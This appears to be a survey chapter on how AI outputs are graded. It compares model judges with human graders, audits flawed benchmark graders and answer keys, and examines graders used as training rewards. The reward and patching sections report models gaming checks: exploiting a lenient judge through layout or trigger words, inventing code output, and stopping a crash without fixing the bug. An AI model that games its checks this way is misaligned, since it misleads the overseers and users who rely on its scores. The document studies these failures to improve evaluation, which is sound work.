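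The judge also did much worse on refusal than on the other criteria. It agreed with the reviewers in 45 of 80 cases on whether a system had properly declined an unanswerable question. A simple rule that looked for a refusal phrase in a short answer agreed with them in 67. Khoeurn and colleagues therefore discarded the judge's verdicts on refusal.

### Whether judges favour their own answers

*Self-preference* is the tendency of a model judge to grade its own answers higher than they deserve. A judge that scores its own answers above its rivals' may simply be right about them, and one that scores itself higher than other judges do may be lenient with everyone, as some of Alexander's graders were. A fairer measure subtracts the leniency:

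self-preference = (judge's score for its own answers − other judges' score for them) − (judge's score for rivals' answers − other judges' score for those).

If a judge gives itself 80 where other judges give it 70, and gives its rivals 75 where others give them 65, the result is zero, because it scores everybody ten points higher than the other judges do. If it gives the rivals 66 instead, the result is 9 points. The measure still depends on the other judges having no favourites.

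In Chauhan and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash graded its own answers and GPT-4o's, with a kappa of 0.95 against the human labels for both. The researchers interpret this as no evidence of self-preference. But equal kappas are weak evidence of fairness because kappa ignores the direction of errors. In a balanced sample of 200 answers, a kappa of 0.95 means about five disagreements. If Gemini wrongly accepted five of its own answers and wrongly rejected five of GPT-4o's, both kappas would be 0.95, but the comparison between the models would shift by 5 percentage points in Gemini's favour. Either reporting false acceptances and false rejections separately for each model or regrading with a judge from another developer would show whether Gemini favoured its own answers.

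### How reliable the people are

Even experts with the same instructions can disagree widely. In *SteuerLLM*, three graders with a background in tax law all agreed on only 3 of 20 statements, and their intraclass correlation was 0.367. This measure is close to 1 when differences in marks come almost entirely from the answers rather than from who graded them. By contrast, in *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), three people who marked exam answers about computer commands had an intraclass correlation of 0.949.

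Some of this disagreement comes from unclear material rather than poor judgment. Borgohain and Mariathas found that consistent differences between physicians, such as a habit of strictness, explained 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench grades, while nearly 82% was specific to particular cases. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, but real medical uncertainty made no difference. Better-written cases might reduce disagreement somewhat, although missing information explained only about 3% of it.

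Fatigue is harder to measure because it would show up as a person grading the same answer differently on another day. HealthBench has only one judgment per physician for each case, so its data can't distinguish a tired physician from one with a different opinion. Long grading times give some reason for concern, since RAND's assistants spent about five hours grading essays.

People can also prefer an answer for reasons other than its accuracy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, studied whether human raters favour responses that agree with the user. They used three public datasets of human choices between chatbot responses: Chatbot Arena, where site visitors vote; Anthropic's HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers choose; and Community Alignment, where the raters come from five countries. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred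 response agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less, in percentage points.

| Comparisons | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| User makes a valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| User makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Agreeing with a valid claim is usually right, so the middle row doesn't indicate a problem. The bottom row does, at least for Chatbot Arena, where raters' preference for agreement was strongest when the user was wrong. Community Alignment's raters leaned slightly against agreement. The preference therefore depends on who the raters are and what their task is. These raters chose the response they preferred, and might have been stricter if asked which one was correct.

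A model classified the claims and responses for this analysis. It matched the majority label of three authors on 275 of 299 test items (92%). But the three had discussed their disagreements before finalizing their labels, which makes the human standard look more reliable than independent grading would.

Knowing who wrote a text can sway people too. *AI与人* (张, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a British study in which staff and students could hardly tell AI feedback on essays from human feedback of the same length. Their opinion of the AI feedback fell once they learned its source, even though the text had not changed, as with the judge in *MARO*.

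### Consistency and correctness

Christodoulou and Wheadon, who run a company that offers AI-assisted marking, distinguish reliability from validity in *The black box of AI assessment* (2026). Reliability is whether the same work would get the same result again, and validity is whether the result measures what it should. Different markers would give the same score on a ten-word spelling test, but that score is weak evidence of how well a pupil writes.

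In the British essay study, led by a team at Cambridge, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 undergraduate essays from three universities. According to 张, each model gave almost the same mark when it saw an essay again, yet only about half of the marks fell in the degree class that the human examiners had chosen. The models marked strong essays too low and weak ones too high, and they rewarded length, wide vocabulary and complex sentences. A marker who gave every essay 60 would be perfectly consistent and would also have a modest average error, since most essays are near the middle. However, the one-half figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two human examiners would have chosen the same class.

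The case that machines are sometimes the more consistent graders rests mainly on comparisons like those in the lower rows of this table.

| Task | Measure | Person and person | Person and machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tasks, by criterion (*MKA*) | agreement | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| Professional work, ranked (*GDPval*) | agreement | 71% | 66% |
| Business cases (*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*) | within ten points | 46.7% | 40% |
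| Short answers (Chauhan and colleagues) | kappa | 0.95 | 0.93 and 0.97 |
| Medical responses (*MeditronFO*) | macro F1 | 0.672 | 0.698 |
| Policy answers (Khoeurn and colleagues) | weighted kappa | 0.354 | 0.520 |
| Programming exam (Habibullah and colleagues) | average gap, of 35 points | 2.61 | 1.64 |

For the reasons given earlier, the two bottom rows overstate the automated grader's advantage, though on the exam that advantage held up in a fairer test. *SteuerLLM* similarly reports a rank correlation of 0.718 between automated scores and the average human score, even though the individual graders often disagreed. An automated grader can evidently track the average of several experts better than one expert does, and it can do so for every answer on a large benchmark.

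One reason to keep human graders as the standard is that every figure in the table is measured against human judgment. A machine's closeness to the average expert matters only because there are reasons to trust experts, such as their training and ability to look things up. Another reason is that human errors are more varied. Two examiners seldom make the same mistake on every paper, whereas a single sentence in a prompt led some models to give a whole class zero. The British team recommends that people decide final marks and that AI check them, flagging work where its mark differs widely from the examiner's.

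More agreement data can't decide between these positions, because a consistent grader and a correct one can produce the same figures. Grading the same answers again measures consistency, but measuring correctness takes evidence that doesn't depend on either grader's opinion, such as running the code, looking up the fact in a source, or planting an error. For open-ended work, the nearest substitute is a panel of experts who see the evidence but not which grader gave which mark. In the business study, reviewers preferred the automated score or called the two equivalent in 74% of comparisons, but that combined figure doesn't show how often they thought the machine was right and the person wrong.

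Reviewers naturally start with the answers on which the human and automated graders disagree, but these don't include any errors that both graders made. Suppose the two agree on 950 of 1,000 answers and are both wrong on 4% of those. Resolving all 50 disagreements would leave 38 errors in place. Checking a random sample of 100 agreed answers would find about four of those errors.

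## Audits of published benchmarks and leaderboards

Researchers sometimes audit the grading of a benchmark that developers already use to compare models. They reread the tasks, rerun the grader on saved answers, or check published scores against the underlying logs. These audits have found graders that never ran, tests that were too weak or too strict, wrong answer keys, and graders that changed between one score and the next.

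Auditors choose benchmarks that they suspect are faulty or whose maintainers have published enough records to check. The cases below therefore show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

### Episodes the grader skipped

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) tests AI agents on several benchmarks and publishes full records of their runs. In one of them, TAU-bench Airline, an agent changes flight reservations for a simulated customer. HAL ran nine models with two scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools. The Tool-Calling scaffold is specific to this benchmark, while the Generalist is meant for any task. The Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling on the 41 of 50 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. A reader could conclude that general-purpose agents do much worse on specialised work.

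Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, traced the gap between the Generalist and Tool-Calling agents in HAL's TAU-bench results to the grader. TAU-bench grades a conversation only after the agent calls an ending tool, such as a transfer to a human, or the simulated customer replies with a stop marker. The Generalist often sent a closing message and stopped without calling such a tool. The customer usually didn't reply with the marker, so the grader never ran and HAL recorded the episode as a failure. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of the Generalist's.

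Liu replayed the recorded actions in a copy of the benchmark's environment and applied the benchmark's own grading rule, without rerunning any agents. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, and the 13-point gap became a tie. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent.

| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist, published | Generalist, all episodes graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49 | 52 | 60 |
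| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51 | 37 | 50 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31 | 10 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38 | 17 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22 | 20 | 32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 29 | 20 | 27 |
| GPT-5 | 44 | 34 | 43 |
| o3 | 49 | 20 | 38 |
| o4-mini | 41 | 18 | 38 |

The Generalist still trails for seven of the nine models, mostly by a few points, and clearly leads for the other two. Each of its figures covers only 40 to 82 episodes, so small gaps are weak evidence of a real difference.

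The corrected comparison is fairer, but 43% is probably an overestimate of the share of tasks the Generalist solved. Most of the gain comes from tasks that only require looking something up, which TAU-bench passes whenever the database ends up unchanged. On tasks that require a change to the database, accuracy rose from 28% to 33%. The 23 episodes that newly passed on these tasks all contain the required change, so HAL had recorded solved tasks as failures.

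Leaving the ungraded episodes out of the average would have made the score 16 points too high instead of 13 points too low. About 59% of the graded episodes passed (0.30 / 0.51), compared with about 27% of the ungraded ones (0.13 / 0.49).

Liu found two other faults in HAL's data. The cost column counted some model calls twice, so one run listed at $149.98 actually cost $74.99. The grader also replays the reference solution through the same software as the agent, and in 68% of 2,334 airline records, the grader's actions appear in the list of the agent's actions. In 58 records, the agent called no tools, but the list makes it appear to have carried out the whole solution. Anyone who studies these records or trains a model on them is therefore partly using the grader's actions.

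HAL's maintainers reproduced all three faults and added notes to the leaderboard within five weeks of Liu's report. The airline page now describes the Generalist's scores as lower bounds, but the scores had not changed by early November. Liu's audit also needed a correction, because its first version missed 73 graded episodes by checking for the grader's actions only at the end of each record.

Server errors can also leave a task without a real grade. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, documents an earlier version of a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. When a model's server kept returning errors, Epoch marked the problem wrong after at least ten retries. This happened on 21 of 290 problems for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 10%. Because Epoch published the count, readers can work out that the model would have scored between 10% and about 17%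 on that run without the errors.

### Agents that score by doing nothing

Some TAU-bench tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to recognise this and refuse. The benchmark passes the agent on these tasks if the database is unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also passes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returns an empty response to every request. It scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

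Running an agent that does nothing tests whether the grader rejects a known wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues also recommend running a program that carries out the reference solution. Even if that program passes every airline task, the grader's Youden's J is only 0.62 when the wrong answers come from the do-nothing agent.

Zhu and colleagues combined such lessons into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in how they judged results, and seven had faults in their tasks that let an agent pass without the intended skill or fail despite having it. All ten had gaps in their reporting. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of them.

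On KernelBench, where models write fast code for graphics chips, weak tests overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. The benchmark compares each program's output with a reference on random inputs, some of which expose few errors. For example, one common function replaces negative numbers with zero, so a program that always returns zero will pass if all the test inputs are negative.

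The checklist also helped reduce an overestimate in CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, by 33 points during its development. The ten benchmarks were chosen for their popularity and to cover a range of skills, so the high rate of faults is hard to dismiss as a few obscure cases. However, that rate may not apply to less prominent benchmarks.

### Patches that stop the crash and leave the bug

Weak tests are a serious concern in security, where a patch that appears to work can hide a flaw that attackers could still use. Several benchmarks for repairing security bugs test a patch only by running one input that used to crash the program. An agent can pass by blocking that input without fixing the underlying bug.

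Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, evaluated patches for 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects. They checked whether each patch stopped the crash and whether it passed the tests that the project's developers had added when they fixed the bug.

| Model | Stops the crash | Passes the developers' tests | Crash-stopping patches that fail the developers' tests |
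|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

The newest model succeeds on nearly all of the benchmark's bugs under the crash criterion but fails on about two in five under the other criterion. The projects' older tests don't show this difference, because at least 94% of each model's patches passed them.

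One of the bugs was in PHP's range() function, which lists the values between two endpoints. It crashed on range(9.9, []), where the second endpoint is an empty list. A defensive patch can stop the crash by raising an error when the endpoints are of different types. But this patch also rejects range(9.9, '0'), which PHP is supposed to accept by converting the text to a number. The patch passes the crash test and all the older tests, and fails only the test that PHP's developers wrote for the fix.

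Scores under the crash criterion also depend heavily on what the prompt contains. When Le and colleagues gave the agent a readable program that triggered the crash, patches for 16 more of the 62 Go bugs passed the crash test, but patches for only four more passed the developers' tests. The same model could therefore score very differently on two benchmarks that use the crash criterion just because one includes such a program in its prompts.

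*PatchBench* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) examined SEC-bench, a benchmark of 300 bugs that uses a single crashing input for each. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of its tasks. In 92 of the tasks, the developers had fixed the bug somewhere other than the functions listed in the crash report. The agent still changed a listed function in 64% of these cases, which suggests that it often prevented the crash at the point where it occurred without finding the cause.

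They then built 213 new tasks in which the cause lies outside the crash report. Patches had to withstand other inputs that trigger the same bug, pass the project's tests, and give the same output as a reference fix on harmless inputs. The table shows five of the 11 agents.

| Agent | Original crashing input | All crashing inputs | All checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
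| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

The single-input check overstated the 11 agents' success rates by a factor of 1.83 on average. OpenHands with GPT-5 ranked fourth under that check but eighth under the full checks. The factor would probably be smaller on an ordinary mix of bugs, because Shen and colleagues chose tasks where guarding the crash site is the wrong repair.

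The stricter criteria can also misgrade patches. Developers write tests for their own fix, so a sound patch that solves the problem differently may fail them. Le and colleagues therefore treat the pass rate on developers' tests as a lower bound on patch quality. The true figure for Claude Opus 4.7 probably lies between this lower bound of 60.7% and the 90.2% measured under the crash criterion.

Le and colleagues also found correct patches that failed for reasons unrelated to the code. In a patch for Fiber, a web framework, the agent fixed the bug and updated a test file, as instructed. The grader then couldn't apply its own changes to the same file and recorded the patch as a failure. In one full run, conflicts like this occurred in about 32% of cases. They solved the problem by restoring the original test files before grading.

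### Tests that reject working code

The SWE-bench benchmarks also grade code with tests that developers wrote for their own fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that it selected in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each candidate.

For the new audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task did not specify. For example, one test file imported a function called get_annotation, so a working solution that used another name failed immediately. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task did not describe. One task described a single problem with a mathematical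 function, but its tests covered three problems.

The auditors chose tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. If those were all impossible and the rest were sound, a perfect model would score 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so little room was left for real improvement.

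Models could exceed that limit if they had memorized the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a parameter named edit_only that the task description didn't clearly specify, and the model mentioned in its reasoning the release that introduced it. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. A higher score could therefore mean that a model had been trained on more of the benchmark.

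OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In the audit, an automated filter examined the instructions, tests and attempted solutions, and flagged 286 tasks for two further reviews.

| | Review with AI agents | Review by engineers |
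|---|---|---|
| Method | Agents ran tests and inspected the code repeatedly; a researcher made the final judgment | Five engineers reviewed each task and escalated disagreements |
| Broken tasks | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Weak tests, as a share of the benchmark | 4.1% | 9.4% |

OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken lies between the two results. The reviews were not fully independent, because the engineers could consult the filter's analysis after forming their own view. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the estimate leaves out any faults in those tasks.

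Models can pass broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes, but the agent review left only 531 sound tasks, so even if the best model solved all of those, it also passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, the minimum is 105. Weak tests, lucky guesses about unstated requirements and memorised fixes could all contribute to these passes. The faults therefore pushed scores in both directions, and nobody can tell from the audit alone whether the published figure was too high or too low.

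A commenter in the LessWrong thread *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* had separately audited every task and judged 15% to 24% unsolvable. This estimate is consistent with OpenAI's, which also counts tasks that are too easy to pass. The commenter told the maintainers about the problem and got no reply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models were copying solutions from the projects' saved histories.

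### Wrong answer keys

Multiple-choice benchmarks avoid most of these difficulties because a program only has to compare letters, but the comparison is useless if the answer key is wrong. MMLU is a widely used exam benchmark with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimated that 6.49% of its questions contain an error, including unclear wording. Reviewers found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined.

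Expert review of every question in a large benchmark is expensive, so auditors sometimes narrow the search by checking the questions on which strong models all disagree with the answer key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a December study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance that ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions. On 69 of them, all 12 models gave the same answer and the key gave another. Yue and Vance resolved 63 of these cases and found that the key was wrong in all 63 and the models' shared answer was right in 61 of those.

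One of these questions asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when the country imports an entertainment system made in China. In the answer key, both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it takes from net exports.

Correcting the 61 keys would raise each model's score by about 1.1 points but could not change the ranking, because all 12 models gave the same answers to those questions. Only wrong keys on questions where models disagree can affect the ranking, and a search for unanimous answers can't find those. The search also missed 51 of 85 wrong keys that the earlier expert review had corrected.

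Those 85 known errors allow a rough estimate of the total number of wrong keys, by the same reasoning as error seeding. The search found 34 of them, or 40%. If it found the same share of all wrong keys, then the 63 it found imply a total of about 158, or 2.9% of the questions. This assumes that models can spot the errors the experts caught as easily as the others.

*From Small to Large* (2026) evaluated 12 models on medical questions and used Claude Opus 5.5 to review the answer key for 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, 107 that all 12 models missed, and 60 that all 12 got right. Claude didn't know which group a question came from or how the models had answered. After a second check, 125 of its objections stood, and 60 of these concerned questions on which the leading models disagreed. Only four of those 60 objections were for a wrong key and two for an outdated one.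 The other 54 were for ambiguous questions or ones with a second defensible answer.

Removing all 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and broke one tie, but otherwise left the ranking the same. However, the reviewer was also a language model and might share mistakes with the models it was checking. The researchers released the flagged questions for clinicians to review.

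*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, checked the answer key against the original exam materials for every question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong answers in the key for the 25 multiple-choice questions in a high-school exam and corrected both before analysing the results.

Mathematicians wrote and checked all of FrontierMath's original problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch released a new version a month later, after human review. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the original 350.

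### Scores from different versions of a grader

Repairing a benchmark makes old and new scores hard to compare. One solution is to regrade saved answers with the new grader, but this can introduce errors. Liu tested this approach on τ²-bench, the successor to TAU-bench, with four versions of the benchmark's grading software.

| Tasks | What changed | Effect of regrading | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
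| Banking | Fixes to the grader | Gemini 3 Flash moves from ninth place to a tie for fifth | Release notes said old and new scores were not comparable |
| Airline | Criteria for 14 of 50 tasks | 77 of 800 grades change; models' scores move by −7 to +2.5 points | Release notes listed the changes but did not mention comparability |
| Telecom | The software misread four files | Four scores fall by 59 to 82 points | Warnings for individual calls, but no error |

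The banking update was an improvement, but it changed the ranking. Regrading only some of a leaderboard's entries would have given those models an unfair advantage.

The telecom scores fell because four files used a slightly different agent name from the one the regrading program expected. In some telecom runs, the agent works alone and operates the customer's tools itself, and the program identifies these runs by the agent's name. It did not recognise the name in the four files, so it rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, and every attempt to use them failed. The program still produced a score, which in one case fell from 99% to 17%. A similar file with the expected name kept its original score. By early November, a volunteer had proposed a fix, but the maintainers had not adopted it or replied to Liu's report.

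Regrading also can't repair a faulty question. In January 2026, Epoch AI found errors in two of FrontierMath's hardest problems. In one case the grader was wrong, so Epoch regraded the saved answers and found that five models had solved the problem. In the other, the problem statement was wrong, so the saved answers addressed a different question. Epoch reran only the models that had scored above 10%, so weaker models could not gain the point.

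### Cheap checks

Benchmark makers could have found most of these faults using information they already had or could easily have collected. The table lists checks that the auditors propose or that follow directly from their methods.

| Fault | Check |
|---|---|
| The grader never ran | Report the share of episodes graded, and count the others separately |
| Tests too weak | Run an agent that does nothing; report scores under both a lenient and a strict criterion |
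| Tests too strict | Read the tasks that strong models keep failing; separate grading failures from wrong answers |
| Wrong answer key | Review the questions that almost every model gets wrong |
| Grader version changed | Name the version beside each score, and publish every grade that changes |

Liu points out that an entry reading "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have stopped readers from drawing conclusions about the Generalist. For regrading, Liu suggests that the program stop with an error when too many replayed actions give different results from the original run. Known errors should also be recorded in the downloadable data, because a note on a website doesn't reach someone who already has a copy.

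Running the reference solution is a good test for broken software, but it can't show that tests are too strict, because the developers wrote the tests to fit that solution. The reference solution would have passed the test file that required get_annotation, for example. Finding overly strict tests requires a second correct solution, preferably from someone who hasn't seen the first.

Reviewers can find many faults with little effort by checking suspicious tasks, but they can't measure how common faults are this way. To do that, they need a random sample from the whole benchmark, including tasks that seem to work. If about 5% of a large benchmark's tasks are faulty, reviewers would need to read about 460 randomly chosen tasks to estimate the rate to within two percentage points.

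## Graders used as training rewards

Developers also use graders during training. The grade a response receives is its *reward*, and the training procedure changes the model to earn higher rewards. A grader that passed the checks described so far can fail in this setting, because those checks use answers that a model has already written, and training moves the model's answers away from these and towards wrong answers that the grader accepts.

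### How training finds a grader's errors

In a widely used method called GRPO, the model writes several responses to the same question and the grader gives each one a reward, usually 1 or 0. The program then computes

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

and makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

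If a group contains one correct response and three wrong ones, and the grader accepts the correct response and one of the wrong ones, the average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Both accepted responses then have an advantage of +1, and the other two have −1, so training reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the correct one. If the feature that misled the grader is easier to produce than a correct answer, it will spread faster. Once the grader accepts all four responses, every advantage is zero and training on that question stops, even if all four are wrong.

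The false acceptance rate therefore rises even though the grader is the same, as it did for the hedging model in the worked example. A misleading feature that appears in 1% of wrong answers before training may appear in most of them afterwards.

### Higher grades without more correct answers

In *When the Judge Gets Played*, Su (2026) found a case like this by accident. Su trained four models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, on each of four mixtures of tasks, for 16 runs in total. For factual questions, GPT-4o supplied the reward by comparing each answer with the reference under the original SimpleQA grading instructions. One run trained Qwen3-4B only on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. GPT-4o also graded the models on 150 questions from SimpleQA Verified, which was not used in training. As a cross-check, Su counted the responses that contained the reference answer or its main words.

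| Model | Judged correct | Contains the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA only | 31.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed tasks | 4.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA only | 4.0% | 4.0% |

Su's percentages imply that GPT-4o accepted 8 answers before the HotpotQA training and 47 after it, and that 7 of the accepted answers contained the reference both times.

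The cross-check is a loose substring match that misses paraphrases, so some of the other 40 accepted answers may be right. But the trained model wrote much longer responses, which should produce more chance matches. The share with a match didn't rise. The run's training curve reached about 95% on SimpleQA, three times the figure in the table. Su calls the table's figures cleaner but doesn't explain the gap.

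Grading the same responses five times gave scores between 32.0% and 34.0%, so random variation in the judge was not the cause. Su blames the responses' layout, which had become more elaborate. When GPT-4o rewrote the untrained model's answers in a more structured layout, their judged accuracy rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. The rewriting was supposed to leave the content unchanged, but Su doesn't report whether it corrected any answers. A second rewriting model raised accuracy to 20.0%, and some of that increase could come from added facts.

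The problem did not appear in any of the other 15 runs, including the one that trained Qwen3-8B on the same data. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that a grader is safe to train against.

### One training run, several results

A measured improvement can depend on the scoring method, as it did with the Qwen3 models retrained to shorten their reasoning. In a small 2026 experiment, a researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 school arithmetic problems. The prompt asked for the final answer inside a pair of tags. One run rewarded correct answers inside the tags, and another rewarded responses whose last number was correct.

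| Scoring method | Before training | Tagged answer rewarded | Last number rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer inside the tags | 10.0% | 27.0% | – |
| Last number | 26.5% | 28.2% | 32.5% |
| Model judge | 46.0% | 48.0% | 32.0% |

The first run gained 17 points under its own reward but less than 2 under the last-number rule. The model had mostly learned to use the tags, which appeared in 41.7% of its responses before training and 89.0% afterwards. In a third run, which rewarded the tags alone, their use rose to 100% and last-number accuracy fell from 22.8% to 2.5%.

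The second run gained 6 points under the last-number rule and lost 14 under the judge. The graded responses also differed, since the judge graded the model's most likely response to each problem and the other methods graded random samples. Each setup ran only once, and the 14-point loss amounts to seven answers because the judge was used on only 50 problems.

### Rules and model judges as rewards

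*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) compared the two main kinds of grader as rewards for mathematics. More than 99% of the answers that three common rule-based graders accepted were correct, but on average the graders accepted only 86% of correct answers. They rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solved harder problems whose answers were more complicated.

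The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with several graders. One was a hybrid that applied the rules first and sent rejected answers to a small model judge. Another hybrid did the same, but with a version of that judge that had extra training in grading. On answers that the rules had rejected, the extra training raised the judge's sensitivity from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%. The table gives the average score on six mathematics benchmarks for the best saved version of the model from each run.

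| Grader used as the reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 |
| Rules | 55.0 |
| Rules, then ordinary judge | 57.3 |
| Rules, then judge trained to grade | 55.6 |

Recovering some of the false rejections added 2.3 points. The judge that did better in validation worked less well as a reward because the model learned to exploit it. After about 450 training steps, the judge's grades rose sharply, while a separate check by GPT-4o showed accuracy falling. By the end of the run, the benchmark scores had collapsed too.

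The ordinary judge also had serious weaknesses. In separate tests it accepted many meaningless answers, but the model never exploited this during training, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the model wasn't capable enough to discover it. A third type of judge, which gives a verdict without written reasoning, was more robust. Its grades stayed within 0.4 percentage points of GPT-4o's throughout training.

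*TinyV* (2025), since published in a peer-reviewed journal, also found that false rejections hold training back. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that in *TinyV*, 38.5% of the 226,000 responses that a rule-based grader rejected were correct, and that sending rejected answers to a small model for a second opinion raised the trained model's scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points. The survey notes that the small model's false acceptance rate is unreported, so nobody can tell how much the trained model could exploit it. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* adds that a strong model judge matters most when the training answers are hard to verify.

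### Which errors training tolerates

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately added different errors to a grader to separate their effects. They trained models to add and subtract decimals, a task for which a program can always compute the correct answer. The table shows true accuracy after training.

| Error built into the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
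|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

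Random grader errors did limited damage. When a grader rejected a particular format, the models learned to avoid it. For example, when a grader rejected every answer written in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and kept improving.

False acceptances that a model could learn to trigger were much worse. With the 10% tolerance, the grader accepted nearly every response by about step 50, which left the model almost nothing to learn from. Narrowing the tolerance to one side of the true value lowered the initial false acceptance rate but produced a worse final model, so the initial rate was a poor predictor of the final model's quality.

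The two words had different effects because models that began with "Certainly" mostly kept doing the arithmetic, while those that learned to write "python" replaced the working that had led to correct answers with code and made-up output.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give a mathematical account of the random case. If p is the share of responses that are wrong, then

rate of change of p = −c × J × p²(1 − p)² / σ,

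where J is Youden's J, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and c is a positive constant that depends on the learning rate. Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. A positive J below 1 slows learning but leads to the same final accuracy. In practice training stops before then. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiments, according to Gupta and Joshi, a model trained without grading errors scored 20.8. At a J of 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

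The "python" grader does not fit this equation. It accepts every correct answer, so its J equals its specificity and can't be negative. Under the equation, accuracy should never have fallen, but it dropped from 20.6% to 0.6%. The equation assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted, whereas this grader accepted or rejected them based on a single word.

The most optimistic results come from Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems and reversed every grade in some groups of responses. With 20% of groups reversed, the average score on 90 other problems was within 1 point of the score after training without errors, though the interval for the difference runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. A reversed group pushes the model in the opposite direction, so the average push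 keeps 1 − 2 × 0.2, or 60%, of its strength and still points the right way.

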